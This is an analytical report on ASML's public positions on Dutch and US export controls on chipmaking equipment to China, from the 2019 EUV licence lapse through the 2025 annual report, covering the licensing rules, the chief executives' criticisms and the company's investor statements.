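# ASML's positions on Dutch and US export controls toward China

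## ASML's machines, the licensing authorities and the blocked EUV sale of 2019

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, makes the machines that chipmakers use to print circuits on silicon, and is the only manufacturer of the most advanced type. Its net sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, of which customers in China accounted for 29.1%, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for that year. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and the Dutch and US governments later extended their controls to older models. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until April 2024, and his successor, Christophe Fouquet, have both criticised parts of those controls. Their arguments depend on what a machine can print and whose licence it needs.

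### What the machines do

Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. The machine projects light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, then shrinks the image and focuses it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Etching and other steps turn the pattern into transistors and wiring, and the chipmaker repeats the cycle for every layer. The finest detail a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

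smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the lenses or mirrors gather and focus light, and k₁ represents the gains the chipmaker can make by tuning the optics and the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures give finer lines.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. The smallest feature size is calculated as k₁ times the wavelength, divided by the aperture. With k₁ at 0.25, the value in the Dutch export rules, this is about 36 nanometres for DUV immersion. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with an aperture of 0.33 the smallest feature is about 10 nanometres.

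Multi-patterning lets a chipmaker print denser layers with an immersion machine than a single exposure allows. The chipmaker splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns, each with its own mask, and prints them in turn so that the second set of lines falls between the first. Each extra exposure adds time, expense and another chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield, the share of working chips on a wafer. ASML markets EUV as a way to avoid these extra steps, since one EUV exposure per layer can replace several.

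Chinese firms such as SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, have nevertheless made advanced chips by multi-patterning, as Reuters reported in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Fouquet said in September 2024 that they would be able to reach the 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometre generations with DUV machines, but that ever-worse yields would make this economically unviable. (The generation names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) But a government that wants the chips for strategic reasons may be willing to pay for the waste.

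ASML continues to service its lithography machines after delivery. The machines need constant maintenance, as Lim (2024) noted in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, and by ASML's count, customers still use about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster or more precise. A rule that stops only new sales therefore lets a Chinese plant keep using and improving the machines it has. In April 2024, the Biden administration was reportedly pressing the Dutch government to halt servicing, which would reduce the existing capacity of such plants.

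### Who decides on a Dutch export

The basic regulation for DUV machines is the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette. Since 1 September 2023, nobody may export the listed chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister for foreign trade. The exporter applies to the Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (CDIU), an office of Dutch Customs (Douane), and names the recipient, the end user and the final destination. The application includes the Douane's form, *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, the contract or order, and a statement from the end user. In the statement, the customer declares that it will use the goods strictly for civil purposes, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What should I do if I have concerns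 about the end user*.

The CDIU itself handles applications for exports to EU and NATO countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. It forwards all others, including those for China, to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which can consult the intelligence services. The CDIU then approves or rejects these applications on the ministry's behalf. The official processing period is eight weeks, and a company can normally object to a refusal (Government of the Netherlands, *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*). Political responsibility has moved between a minister and a state secretary as cabinets changed. The ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that the state secretary for foreign trade, or officials acting in the state secretary's name, issued every licence.

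An individual licence covers one transaction whose product, value, end user and end use are known beforehand. A global licence runs for a year and covers a type of goods up to a set amount, often for several customers. The number of licences is therefore a poor guide to the number of machines. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in February 2024 that a company can make several exports under one licence. The government had expected only 24 applications at the start of the 2023 rule and 20 a year afterwards.

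The minister can attach conditions to a licence, limit it, or revoke it on grounds that include national foreign and security policy. ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the minister had partly revoked one of its licences around the end of 2023.

Officials stress that a licence requirement is not a ban. The Foreign Ministry told Computable, a Dutch IT publication, that the cabinet would decide on each application separately. Outsiders cannot check how readily licences for chip equipment are granted. The ministry counted 740 licences for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan between October 2020 and October 2025. That figure covers far more than chip equipment, and the ministry does not disclose refusals.

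Exports for maintaining controlled machines have also needed a licence since 2023, according to the ministry's answers to Nieuwsuur. When the government widened the list in 2024, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the change also covered services and specific spare parts for the less advanced machines. Parts that customers can easily buy elsewhere still do not need a licence.

ASML's stated position is that the state decides what it may export and the company complies. It told Nieuwsuur (2025) that a supplier cannot itself judge whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. Asked about five shipments in 2024 to Chinese customers with alleged links to the defence industry, ASML said the items were older, generic parts that needed no licence, and it declined to discuss customers. When the programme asked whether it felt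 responsible for deliveries that might strengthen China's military, ASML repeated that the Dutch government determines what it may export. This fully answers the legal question but doesn't address what ASML should do with goods that no rule covers.

### How US rules reach a Dutch machine

US export rules can apply to goods made abroad if they contain American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, sets out the test in *Part 734*, which defines the rules' scope. ASML's machines contain American parts, and two of the company's factories are in the United States, in Wilton and San Diego.

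Under the US de minimis rule, the exporter calculates what share of a machine's total value comes from controlled US-origin parts and any US software supplied with it. A machine shipped to China normally falls under US jurisdiction only if that share exceeds 25%, in which case the exporter may need a US licence.

Section 734.4(a) lists cases with no minimum, in which any controlled US content is enough. Paragraph (a)(3) covered ASML's mid-range immersion machines. It applies to a specific class of lithography equipment if the buyer will use it to develop or produce "advanced-node" chips. An earlier BIS text identified the class by another item number but worked the same way. BIS introduced the control in its October 2023 rules, issued in the Federal Register as *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

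The zero threshold does not apply if the country from which the machine is first exported has that equipment on its own export control list. The ordinary 25% rule applies instead, and a machine with less than 25% American content is outside US jurisdiction. An allied government can thus regain authority over its own exporter by controlling the same machine itself.

In September 2024, the Netherlands added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its list of machines that need an export licence, through the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published in the Staatscourant. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML cited section 734.4(a)(3) of the US export rules and said it would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. Members of the Dutch parliament had earlier questioned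 what the American control meant for Dutch sovereignty, and Reuters described the change as The Hague taking oversight back. The Dutch rule covers every export of these models from the Netherlands to a destination outside the EU, whereas paragraph (a)(3) had covered only machines bound for advanced chip production.

BIS has since added further cases in which any US content is enough for US rules to apply. Under paragraph (a)(8), a single US-origin chip inside a listed machine can make a shipment to China subject to US rules, unless another part of the regulations exempts it. For equipment full of electronics, those exemptions matter more than the percentage of US content. ASML's annual report for 2025 also describes two US restrictions that apply regardless of a machine's American content. The US government requires licences for dealings with certain Chinese companies, and it limits the support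 that US persons may give to advanced chip plants in China, even for equipment of non-US origin. ASML writes in the report that "we do not control the licensing process or approval criteria".

### The controls, machine by machine

The Dutch rules classify immersion machines by resolution and overlay, which is the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on one it has already printed. The control applies only to machines with a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer. Multi-patterning requires good overlay, so overlay is a sensible criterion. The 2023 rule covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, and the 2024 rule added those up to 2.40 nanometres.

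| Machine | Authority | Start of control |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Netherlands | Licence already required in 2019; the last one for China expired on 30 June 2019 |
| NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion | Netherlands | 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced chip production | United States | Rules published on 17 October 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, all exports outside the EU | Netherlands | 7 September 2024 |
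| Certain metrology and inspection tools, which measure printed patterns and find defects | Netherlands | 1 April 2025 |
| NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion | EU control list, with the Netherlands still issuing the licences | 15 November 2025 |

The Dutch metrology rule took effect on 1 April 2025, under Article III of the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). According to the explanatory note, the minister chose that date to give companies time to prepare. ASML's annual report lists the expansion as "effective January 15, 2025", but that is the day the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, published the regulation. The regulation also added controls on equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1%, so it covers upgrades as well as new tools.

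The EU entry is also narrower than ASML suggests when it writes that the EU list now includes "our DUV immersion lithography systems". The conversion table in the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), in the Staatscourant, shows that only the more precise class of these systems moved to the EU list. The NXT:1970i, the NXT:1980i and the metrology tools stayed on the Dutch national list. ASML is right that the change made no practical difference to it, since all these products already needed a Dutch licence and Customs converted existing licences automatically.

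### The EUV licence that lapsed in 2019

The EUV dispute came before all the DUV rules. SMIC ordered EUV equipment from ASML in April 2018. ASML held a Dutch export licence for China, but it expired on 30 June 2019 before any machine had shipped. The usual eight-week period for considering a renewal passed without a new licence, according to eeNews Analog's *China warns Netherlands over blocked ASML export*.

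US officials lobbied the Dutch government for months, according to a later Reuters report based on US government sources and summarised by the electronics news site Evertiq. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited in July 2019, the White House security official Charles Kupperman showed him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China obtaining the technology. Shortly afterwards, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, which stopped the sale of a $150 million machine. The offices of Rutte and Kupperman declined to comment.

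ASML presented the delay as a matter of procedure. After the first press reports of it, in November 2019, the South China Morning Post quoted a spokeswoman as saying that "ASML just follows the law" in *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*. The law required a licence, ASML had applied for one, and it could not ship until the Dutch government had decided. The spokeswoman told the newspaper that it was incorrect to say ASML was giving in to American pressure, and that the company did not comment on pending applications. SMIC described the delivery as still at the "paperwork" stage.

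ASML's denial and the Reuters account can both be true, because ASML was describing its own conduct and could not ship the machine without a licence. It left the Dutch government to explain why the licence had not been renewed, although Wennink said he was surprised at how long the renewal was taking. Some later accounts confuse the legal basis for the block. Lim, for example, attributes it to US rules imposed in 2019, but the sale was blocked because the Dutch government did not renew ASML's export licence.

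The application was still under review a year after the old licence had expired. By then, van Gerven wrote in *ASML “highly unlikely” to obtain EUV export license to China*, an unnamed source had told Bloomberg that approval was "highly unlikely". ASML said it would sell EUV machines to Chinese customers if it could, but it did not seem troubled by a possible refusal. It reasoned that the world would want the chips anyway, so demand for the machines would come from elsewhere. The company could take that view in 2020 because most of its EUV machines went to Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

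No EUV sale to China has gone ahead since. But in June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they were concerned China might have EUV technology. ASML had denied earlier rumours of non-compliance. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, answered questions from parliament on 10 July in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026). He wrote that the authorities were taking no enforcement action at that time, and would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

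## Peter Wennink's warnings and the first DUV controls, 2021 to April 2024

By 2021 ASML could not sell EUV machines to China, and over the next two years the US government pressed the Dutch to stop sales of immersion DUV machines as well. Peter Wennink publicly opposed this for the rest of his time as chief executive. He argued that China would eventually build its own machines, that controls would hurt the US economy, and that broad limits on DUV machines would disrupt the supply of ordinary chips. ASML's formal statements were much calmer, and with each new rule the company told investors it expected no material effect on its finances.

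### What Wennink argued

At an online industry event in April 2021, Wennink said that export controls were "not the right way to manage your economic risks". According to the South China Morning Post's *ASML CEO says controlling chip sales to China won't work*, he accepted that China would need a long time to build its own chip equipment without foreign technology. But he expected it to succeed, and foreign companies would then lose one of the world's largest chip markets. Citing estimates from the US Commerce Department, he said the US would probably lose $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 jobs if the chip trade between the two countries ended completely.

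Wennink repeated his warning about Chinese self-sufficiency on 25 January 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan were close to joining the American controls. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that appeared in Data Center Knowledge's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023), that Chinese chipmakers want to buy foreign machines because they have to compete with global rivals. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said. He added that the laws of physics were the same in China and that more pressure would make the Chinese redouble their efforts.

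Wennink spoke more bluntly on the television programme Nieuwsuur in early September 2023, days after the first Dutch licence rule for DUV machines took effect. He called completely isolating China "hopeless", according to Asia Financial's *Threat of More Chip Curbs Spurs Warnings on China Innovation*. He said China had 1.4 billion people, many of them smart, who would find solutions that nobody in the West had thought of: "You force them to become very innovative." He cited electric cars, where Chinese firms had just shocked the German industry at its own motor show.

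The warning about ordinary chips also dates from January 2023. In the Financial Times, Wennink asked the Dutch government for "reasonable" controls that would not have a "major impact" on key industries, as quoted in *US chips ban won't deter China from technological cooperation* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A broad ban on DUV machines could disrupt supply chains for PCs, cars, smartphones and energy infrastructure, according to Meyer (2023) in the Fortune article *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S*. This is because DUV machines print most of the layers in chips of every kind, and Chinese plants make many of the cheap ones.

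Wennink also complained that the controls were unfair. In December 2022 he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that ASML had already given up enough by losing its EUV sales to China. He said American toolmakers earned more than 25% of their revenue in China, compared with only 15% for ASML (Caixin Global, *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China*, 2022). He also pointed out that American companies could still sell Chinese customers chips made on EUV machines (van Gerven, *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*). The EUV ban had also brought American toolmakers extra business, because it led SMIC to rely more on multi-patterning, which takes more etching and deposition equipment.

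### Would China have built the machines anyway?

Wennink's first claim counts against the controls only if they made China try harder to build good lithography machines than it otherwise would have. China's eventual success would not be enough to show this. If Beijing was already trying as hard as it could, the controls only denied it machines.

The main reply to Wennink is that China's efforts are much older than the controls. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's main lithography company, dates from 2002, seventeen years before the EUV licence lapsed. An SMEE engineer told Reuters, in remarks that Asia Financial repeated, that the company began without any background in lithography. For its first machines, it learned from used equipment that it had bought and from published patents and research. Beijing's industrial plan Made in China 2025, announced in 2015, also made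 semiconductors a priority, and the government aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. (The five-year plan that is often cited alongside it began in 2021, after the EUV block, so it is weaker evidence.)

This shows that China wanted to make its own lithography machines before the controls, but the controls may still have intensified the effort. After two decades, SMEE still had no immersion machine in commercial production. Chinese chipmakers bought from ASML, and SMIC had ordered an EUV machine in 2018. A new toolmaker needs customers who will run its early, unreliable machines and report what goes wrong. A chipmaker has little reason to volunteer while it can buy from ASML, but controls give it one. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, made a similar point to the New York Times in 2023, saying that Chinese companies could previously choose between national resilience and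 commercial motives, but "now they don't have that choice".

Press reports about Chinese chip subsidies also fit Wennink's account. When he spoke to Bloomberg in January 2023, Beijing was reportedly pausing its costly subsidies. By September it reportedly planned to put $40 billion into the domestic industry. The Dutch announced and introduced their DUV controls between those two dates, but two press reports can't establish that the controls caused the change.

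The Huawei phone that came out around the time of the Nieuwsuur interview is weaker support for Wennink's warning. Liang and Lin's *ASML CEO warns against 'compelling China to be innovative'* connected the warning with the phone's processor, which SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. But SMIC did this by getting more out of immersion machines, which takes a different skill from building them.

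The Danish Institute for International Studies gave another reply in *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*. It noted that supporters and critics of China had greeted one announced breakthrough after another for three or four years, but the commercial results were still missing. SMEE's lithography equipment had "yet to make it from the lab to the fab". On this view, the controls had so far held China back more than any extra Chinese effort had moved it forward.

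Wennink conceded much of this, since he said each time that China would need time. Supporters of controls want that delay. A government worried about Chinese military computing over the next ten years may gladly accept a stronger Chinese industry afterwards. ASML would be left with a new competitor and a smaller market, so it has much more reason to care about what follows the delay. Its *Annual Report 2022* already listed competitors "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency" among its risks.

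### The costs to the US and to chip buyers

Wennink's figures for the American economy assumed a complete break in the chip trade, which Washington has never imposed, so they are best read as an upper limit. The partial controls of October 2022 did hurt some American toolmakers. Lam Research expected them to reduce its 2023 revenue by as much as $2.5 billion and announced 1,300 job cuts, about 7% of its workforce, according to Global Times. But memory chip makers, which are important Lam customers, were cutting investment at the same time, so the controls probably don't explain all of the layoffs. Going by Wennink's own complaint to NRC, American toolmakers could also gain from controls on ASML, even while losing from controls on themselves.

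The warning about ordinary chips has never been properly tested, because no government imposed the broad DUV ban it concerned. The 2023 controls still let most Chinese plants buy the older immersion machines. A shortage would have been hard to detect in any case, because much of the industry spent 2023 working off excess stock.

Wennink may have had some influence on how narrow the rules were. ASML had no representatives at the government negotiations, which he called "geopolitical, not geobusiness", but he told analysts that the company was "definitely part of the discussion" and explained how the industry works. He also acknowledged that ASML could profit if every bloc built its own chip plants, because this less efficient arrangement would require more machines. Wennink called that positive for ASML on balance, "but that's a bit selfish", as Meyer reported.

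### What the company told investors

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese plants without a licence. Within days, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, ASML's US management told employees in the US by email that they "must refrain" from servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China "until further notice", while the company worked out which plants the rules covered. The instruction applied to foreign nationals living in the US as well as to citizens. A spokeswoman confirmed the email was genuine and called the step a precaution. ASML's shares fell 18% in the week after the rules came out, according to The Wire China, and recovered only when the company reassured investors.

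In its quarterly results on 19 October, ASML (2022) said that the new rules did not change the rules for lithography machines shipped from the Netherlands. It expected a "limited" direct effect on its 2023 shipments. According to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), Wennink conceded an indirect effect. About 5% of the order backlog, or roughly €1.9 billion, was for Chinese plants that met the US criteria. These plants might not get the other tools they needed from American suppliers, and so might not take ASML's machines either. He added that ASML had more than enough demand elsewhere and was "fully committed to comply with all applicable regulations".

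In BNN Bloomberg's *ASML Sees 'Fairly Limited' Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022), chief financial officer Roger Dassen attributed the small direct effect to ASML being "a European company with limited US technology". This was a sound reading of the 25% de minimis threshold, which protected the company until BIS removed it a year later for mid-range immersion machines bound for advanced plants.

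Reports of a deal between the US, the Netherlands and Japan followed in late January 2023. On 28 January, ASML (2023) said it expected no material effect on that year's results, citing officials' remarks, the time legislation would take and the state of the market. It added that its Chinese business was mostly in mature chips, but would not yet predict the longer-term effect.

The annual report published soon afterwards disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data relating to ASML's proprietary technology. ASML initially found that the theft was not material to its business, but said that "certain export control regulations may have been violated". It was adding safeguards and had reported the incident to the authorities. These included the Dutch and US authorities, according to an unnamed source cited in Silicon Canals' *ASML says ex-employee in China stole data*, which noted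 that nobody knew whether the employee had links to the Chinese government or how useful the data would be. Export rules cover technical information as well as machines, so a theft can put the victim in breach. It also gives China a way to learn from ASML that licence requirements cannot prevent. Wennink later said he had complained to senior Chinese politicians when he felt that China was not respecting the company's intellectual property.

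On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government outlined its DUV controls. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need to apply for licences to export its "most advanced" immersion machines. The government had not defined the term, so ASML interpreted it as the NXT:2000i and later models, which proved correct. ASML expected no material effect on its outlook for 2023 or its longer-term scenarios, because customers making mature chips could use older immersion machines and the scenarios depended on worldwide demand rather than on where the machines went. This statement did not include a general promise to comply.

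When the Dutch government published the regulation on 30 June, ASML wrote in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it would "continue to comply with applicable export regulations, including Dutch, EU and US regulations". It repeated that the effect would not be material. In its first licensing decision, the government allowed ASML to keep shipping the controlled models to China from 1 September until the end of the year, according to TiPost's *Dutch Government Approves Export of Most Advanced Chip Machines to China*.

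On 17 October 2023, after BIS extended its rules to the older immersion machines, ASML conceded more than it had before, writing that the measures would probably affect the "regional split" of its system sales in the medium to long term (*Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*, 2023). It still expected no material effect on its outlook for 2023 or its scenarios for 2025 and 2030. Both statements can be true only if customers elsewhere buy what Chinese customers cannot. ASML now described itself as "fully committed to comply" with the law in the countries where it operates. Bits&Chips (2023) reported that Wennink told analysts the NXT:1980 was "off limits for a handful of fabs", but not for the vast majority of Chinese customers.

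ASML used the same compliance sentence in its statement of 1 January 2024. The Dutch government had partly revoked a 2023 licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, apparently the one granted in September, and ASML said this affected "a small number of customers in China". It expected no material effect on its outlook for 2023, which had already ended.

### Chinese sales triple

In January 2023 Wennink expected sales to China that year to be "about the same" as in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023*. ASML had sold about €2.16 billion of machines there in 2022, or 14% of its net system sales. Those sales tripled in 2023 to more than €6.4 billion, or 29% of net system sales according to Counterpoint Research. China's share was 46% in the third quarter and 39% in the fourth, according to TrendForce. China accounted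 for 26.3% of the year's total net sales, which include service and upgrades.

ASML attributed its Chinese deliveries to a backlog of old orders. It said Chinese customers had for two years received far fewer machines than they ordered, because worldwide demand exceeded what it could build. Other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, often because their plants weren't ready, and this freed machines for buyers whose demand the company "could not initially meet", according to its *Annual Report 2023*. Dassen said at a press conference in January 2024 that the Chinese deliveries were for orders from as early as 2022, IO+ reported in *Growth ASML depends on talent*.

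This explains why ASML had machines to ship, but it explains less well why Chinese companies had ordered so many. Washington was already pressing the Dutch to stop immersion sales in 2022, so buyers had reason to order early. Wennink said in January 2023 that the first effect of the US rules had been to push Chinese chipmakers to invest in capacity for slightly less sophisticated chips. Buyers then had until the end of 2023, when the licence ran out, to get the best machines. In November, the value of China's imports of Dutch lithography equipment was up 1,050% on a year earlier, according to Evertiq. Some of this was probably a rush to beat the controls, though the published figures don't separate it from the backlog. The boom also raised ASML's own share of sales from China above the 25% that Wennink had attributed to his American competitors, so the comparison he had made to NRC no longer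 held.

On 24 January 2024, Dassen said that ASML should expect no licences that year to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China, and that a "handful" of plants would not get the NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i either. The Dutch and US governments had told ASML in 2023 that they would refuse certain licences and had since confirmed it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). ASML was now planning as though the licence requirement for the newer immersion machines were a ban, although Dutch officials might stress that it was not.

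The company estimated that the controls would affect 10% to 15% of its Chinese sales. Reuters, in *ASML expects US, Dutch export rules to hit China sales*, applied the percentage to DUV machines only, while other reports applied it to all sales in China. Based on the 2023 figure of €6.4 billion for China, the affected sales would be between €640 million and €960 million, or about 2% to 3.5% of ASML's total net sales that year. So the company had good grounds for calling the effect immaterial. Its statements were more relaxed than its chief executive because they were about revenue over the next few years, when other customers could take the machines, while Wennink's main fear was a Chinese competitor much later.

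### Wennink after ASML

In July 2024, three months after he retired, Wennink told the Dutch radio station BNR that discussions about the export controls took place "on the basis of ideology", not facts, content, numbers or data. ASML had had customers and staff in China for 30 years, he said, "so you also have obligations". Sterling's *Former ASML CEO says China chip fight will continue* reports that he confirmed lobbying where possible to keep the restrictions from becoming too tight, and that he suspected some people in Washington took him for a friend of China. He rejected the label, saying he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders.

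The charge of ideology is difficult to judge from outside because governments keep much of their security evidence secret. American officials did show the Dutch prime minister an intelligence report before his government decided not to renew the EUV licence, so they at least presented a factual case. Wennink's list of friends also leaves out the governments' question of what the Chinese military might do with the chips. A chief executive can fairly say that this question is not his to answer, but he has less basis for saying that the governments that must answer it are ignoring the facts.

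## Christophe Fouquet's criticism and the forecasts of Chinese sales, 2024 to 2025

In his first year as chief executive, Christophe Fouquet criticised the export controls more openly than Wennink had in office, and he questioned Washington's reasons for them. ASML told investors to expect a much smaller Chinese business in 2025, but it shrank by only about 7%.

### From mature chips to European independence

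Fouquet first disputed the complaint that China makes too many cheap chips. In an interview that the German business newspaper Handelsblatt published on 8 July 2024, he argued that the world needs the mature chips made there. Demand for them was rising, he said, but thin margins kept other chipmakers from expanding, and Europe could not cover half of its own needs. "There is no point in stopping someone from producing something you need," he said, as quoted by Lim (2024) in *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*. He added that people had learned from Russian gas that they must find alternatives but had not yet applied that lesson to chips, and that governments worried about China should build their own factories before making production harder there.

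The gas comparison partly supports his opponents' case, because it illustrates the danger of depending on a rival. Fouquet accepted that point but objected to the order in which governments were acting. Alternatives are also hard to pay for. Lim noted that analysts doubted whether subsidised plants for mature chips could survive on such low margins, and the industry group SEMI counted 18 Chinese projects for these chips starting up that year, more than in any other country. ASML would also sell machines to the new Western plants, so it had little to lose from this advice.

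Fouquet made his best-known remark on 4 September 2024, at a Citi conference in New York. He said the American-led campaign had become more "economically motivated" over time and that the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He expected more pressure for restrictions and more push-back, and hoped the two would reach an equilibrium, because businesses want clarity and stability. Washington had been pressing ASML since April to stop servicing some of its machines in China, and the Dutch prime minister had said days before the conference that he would carefully weigh the company's economic interests.

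Fouquet also said at Citi that the existing controls were slowing China's progress in chipmaking. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about motives, because slowing Chinese chipmaking is Washington's stated aim, even if American companies benefit too. His position is consistent if he meant that the existing controls were enough and that further ones would add little security. He would then need to show that the next restriction would hardly slow China's advanced plants. That would be hard to show for a servicing ban, because lithography machines need constant maintenance.

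By October he had moved on to the question of who should decide. In Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions* (2024), he predicted that the US would keep pressing its allies and asked, "What is right for Europe?" In The Economist in March 2025, he said more firmly that Europe should "decide for itself what it wants" and not let anyone dictate to it, and that its leading companies might leave if they did not get the support they needed. Van Gerven (2025), who quotes these remarks in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, thought that leaving had never been realistic for a company with such a large European supply chain. Fouquet had recently told the Dutch television programme Buitenhof that ASML was extremely likely to stay.

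The appeal to European independence does not settle what Europe should decide. The Dutch government had by then let the EUV licence lapse, written its own DUV rules and taken over licensing for two more models. American pressure contributed to these decisions, but the Dutch government may also have agreed with the American argument for the controls.

Van Gerven judged Fouquet more outspoken than Wennink about the American-led bans. That seems right about their comments on the motives for the bans. While in office, Wennink complained that the controls were unfair to ASML and called isolating China hopeless, but he spoke of "ideology" only after he retired. The two men differ more in what they expected of China. Wennink kept warning that it would build whatever it could not buy. Fouquet told Handelsblatt that China was a decade behind the US in chip technology and would struggle to recreate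 EUV machines. If he is right, the competitor Wennink feared is a long way off, and the controls have delayed China more than Wennink's warnings suggested.

### The security case

Two days after the Citi conference, the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced the licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. "I'm making this decision for our safety," she said, according to Reuters. She explained that technological developments had increased the security risks of exporting them. This is plausible, because SMIC's use of multi-patterning on immersion machines had shown that an older model can become more sensitive as its users learn to make more advanced chips with it.

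The American government made a broader case. On 2 December 2024 it restricted 140 more companies, including leading Chinese chip firms, to keep the technology out of military use. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the US would work with its allies to "proactively and aggressively safeguard" their technologies and know-how, Fortune (2024) reported. An outsider can't work out from his remark or Klever's how much a given ASML machine adds to Chinese military power. But the remarks partly answer Fouquet's charge, because the Dutch government gave security reasons of its own despite its strong economic interest in protecting ASML.

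### How ASML described the licensing changes

In its statement of 6 September 2024, ASML called Klever's decision a "technical change" that would "harmonize the approach for issuing export licenses", and said it expected no effect on its financial outlook. The government said the requirement applied to only a small part of the affected companies' products, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

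"Technical change" is a fair description for the machines that already needed an American licence, but less so for the exports that only the Dutch rule covered, which included specially designed parts, software and technology. ASML's *Annual Report 2024* lists both under the heading "New export control restrictions" and repeats that this was a technical change that made the Dutch government the "sole licensing authority" for shipping the machines from the Netherlands.

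ASML issued two statements about the American rules of 2 December 2024. In the first, *ASML statement on updated US export restrictions*, ASML (2024) said it was still assessing their effect on the company. As in March 2023, it added that its long-term scenarios were based on worldwide demand and would not change. In the second, *ASML Expects Impact of Updated Export Restrictions to Fall Within Outlook for 2025*, ASML (2024) said the US had added metrology and software to its list of restricted technologies, and more plants, mainly in China, to its list of restricted locations.

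In the second statement, ASML also said that it might be unable to export immersion machines to those plants if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment. It expected no direct material effect in 2024 and expected the 2025 effect to fall within the outlook it had already given. Teng reported in *ASML sticks to guidance despite new US curbs on China's tech advancement* that the US government had exempted ASML from the new rule on foreign-made goods. The US commerce secretary said that America needed its allies on board. The effect on ASML therefore depended largely on the Dutch government, which published its own controls on certain metrology tools six weeks later.

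In these statements, ASML refers to "the Dutch government" or "the Dutch authorities" and never names the CDIU, the customs licensing office. It also does not name the CDIU in the export control pages of its 2024 and 2025 annual reports. The omission is reasonable because the Foreign Ministry decides on applications for China.

### The annual reports for 2024 and 2025

ASML's annual reports are more guarded than its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is in interviews. The report for 2024 states that the company continues to "educate governments" about chipmaking so that they understand the possible effects of their measures. The next year's report states that "we share relevant dynamics with governments" for the same purpose. The new phrase is vaguer and more polite, as it no longer implies that officials need teaching. Both reports mention that ASML shares its views with governments, but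 Fouquet's interviews set out what the company asks governments to do, while the reports' export control pages do not.

ASML also changed its passage on licences. In the 2024 report, it wrote that deliveries to countries such as China depended on "our ability to obtain required licenses and approvals". In the 2025 report, it added that it does not control the licensing process or the approval criteria. ASML wrote this about American measures, but it is equally true of Dutch ones. On the 2025 page about export controls, the company also warns that changes in the rules "may have a material impact" on the volume, mix and timing of sales. The equivalent page for 2024 has no such warning. For years ASML had responded to each new rule by saying it expected no material effect. Those statements were about particular rules, so they are compatible with a warning about future changes in general.

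The change from "fully committed" to "committed" to complying with the law is probably editing, since ASML reorganised and shortened much of this chapter in 2025. Companies also write risk factors partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so a single word is weak evidence of ASML's position.

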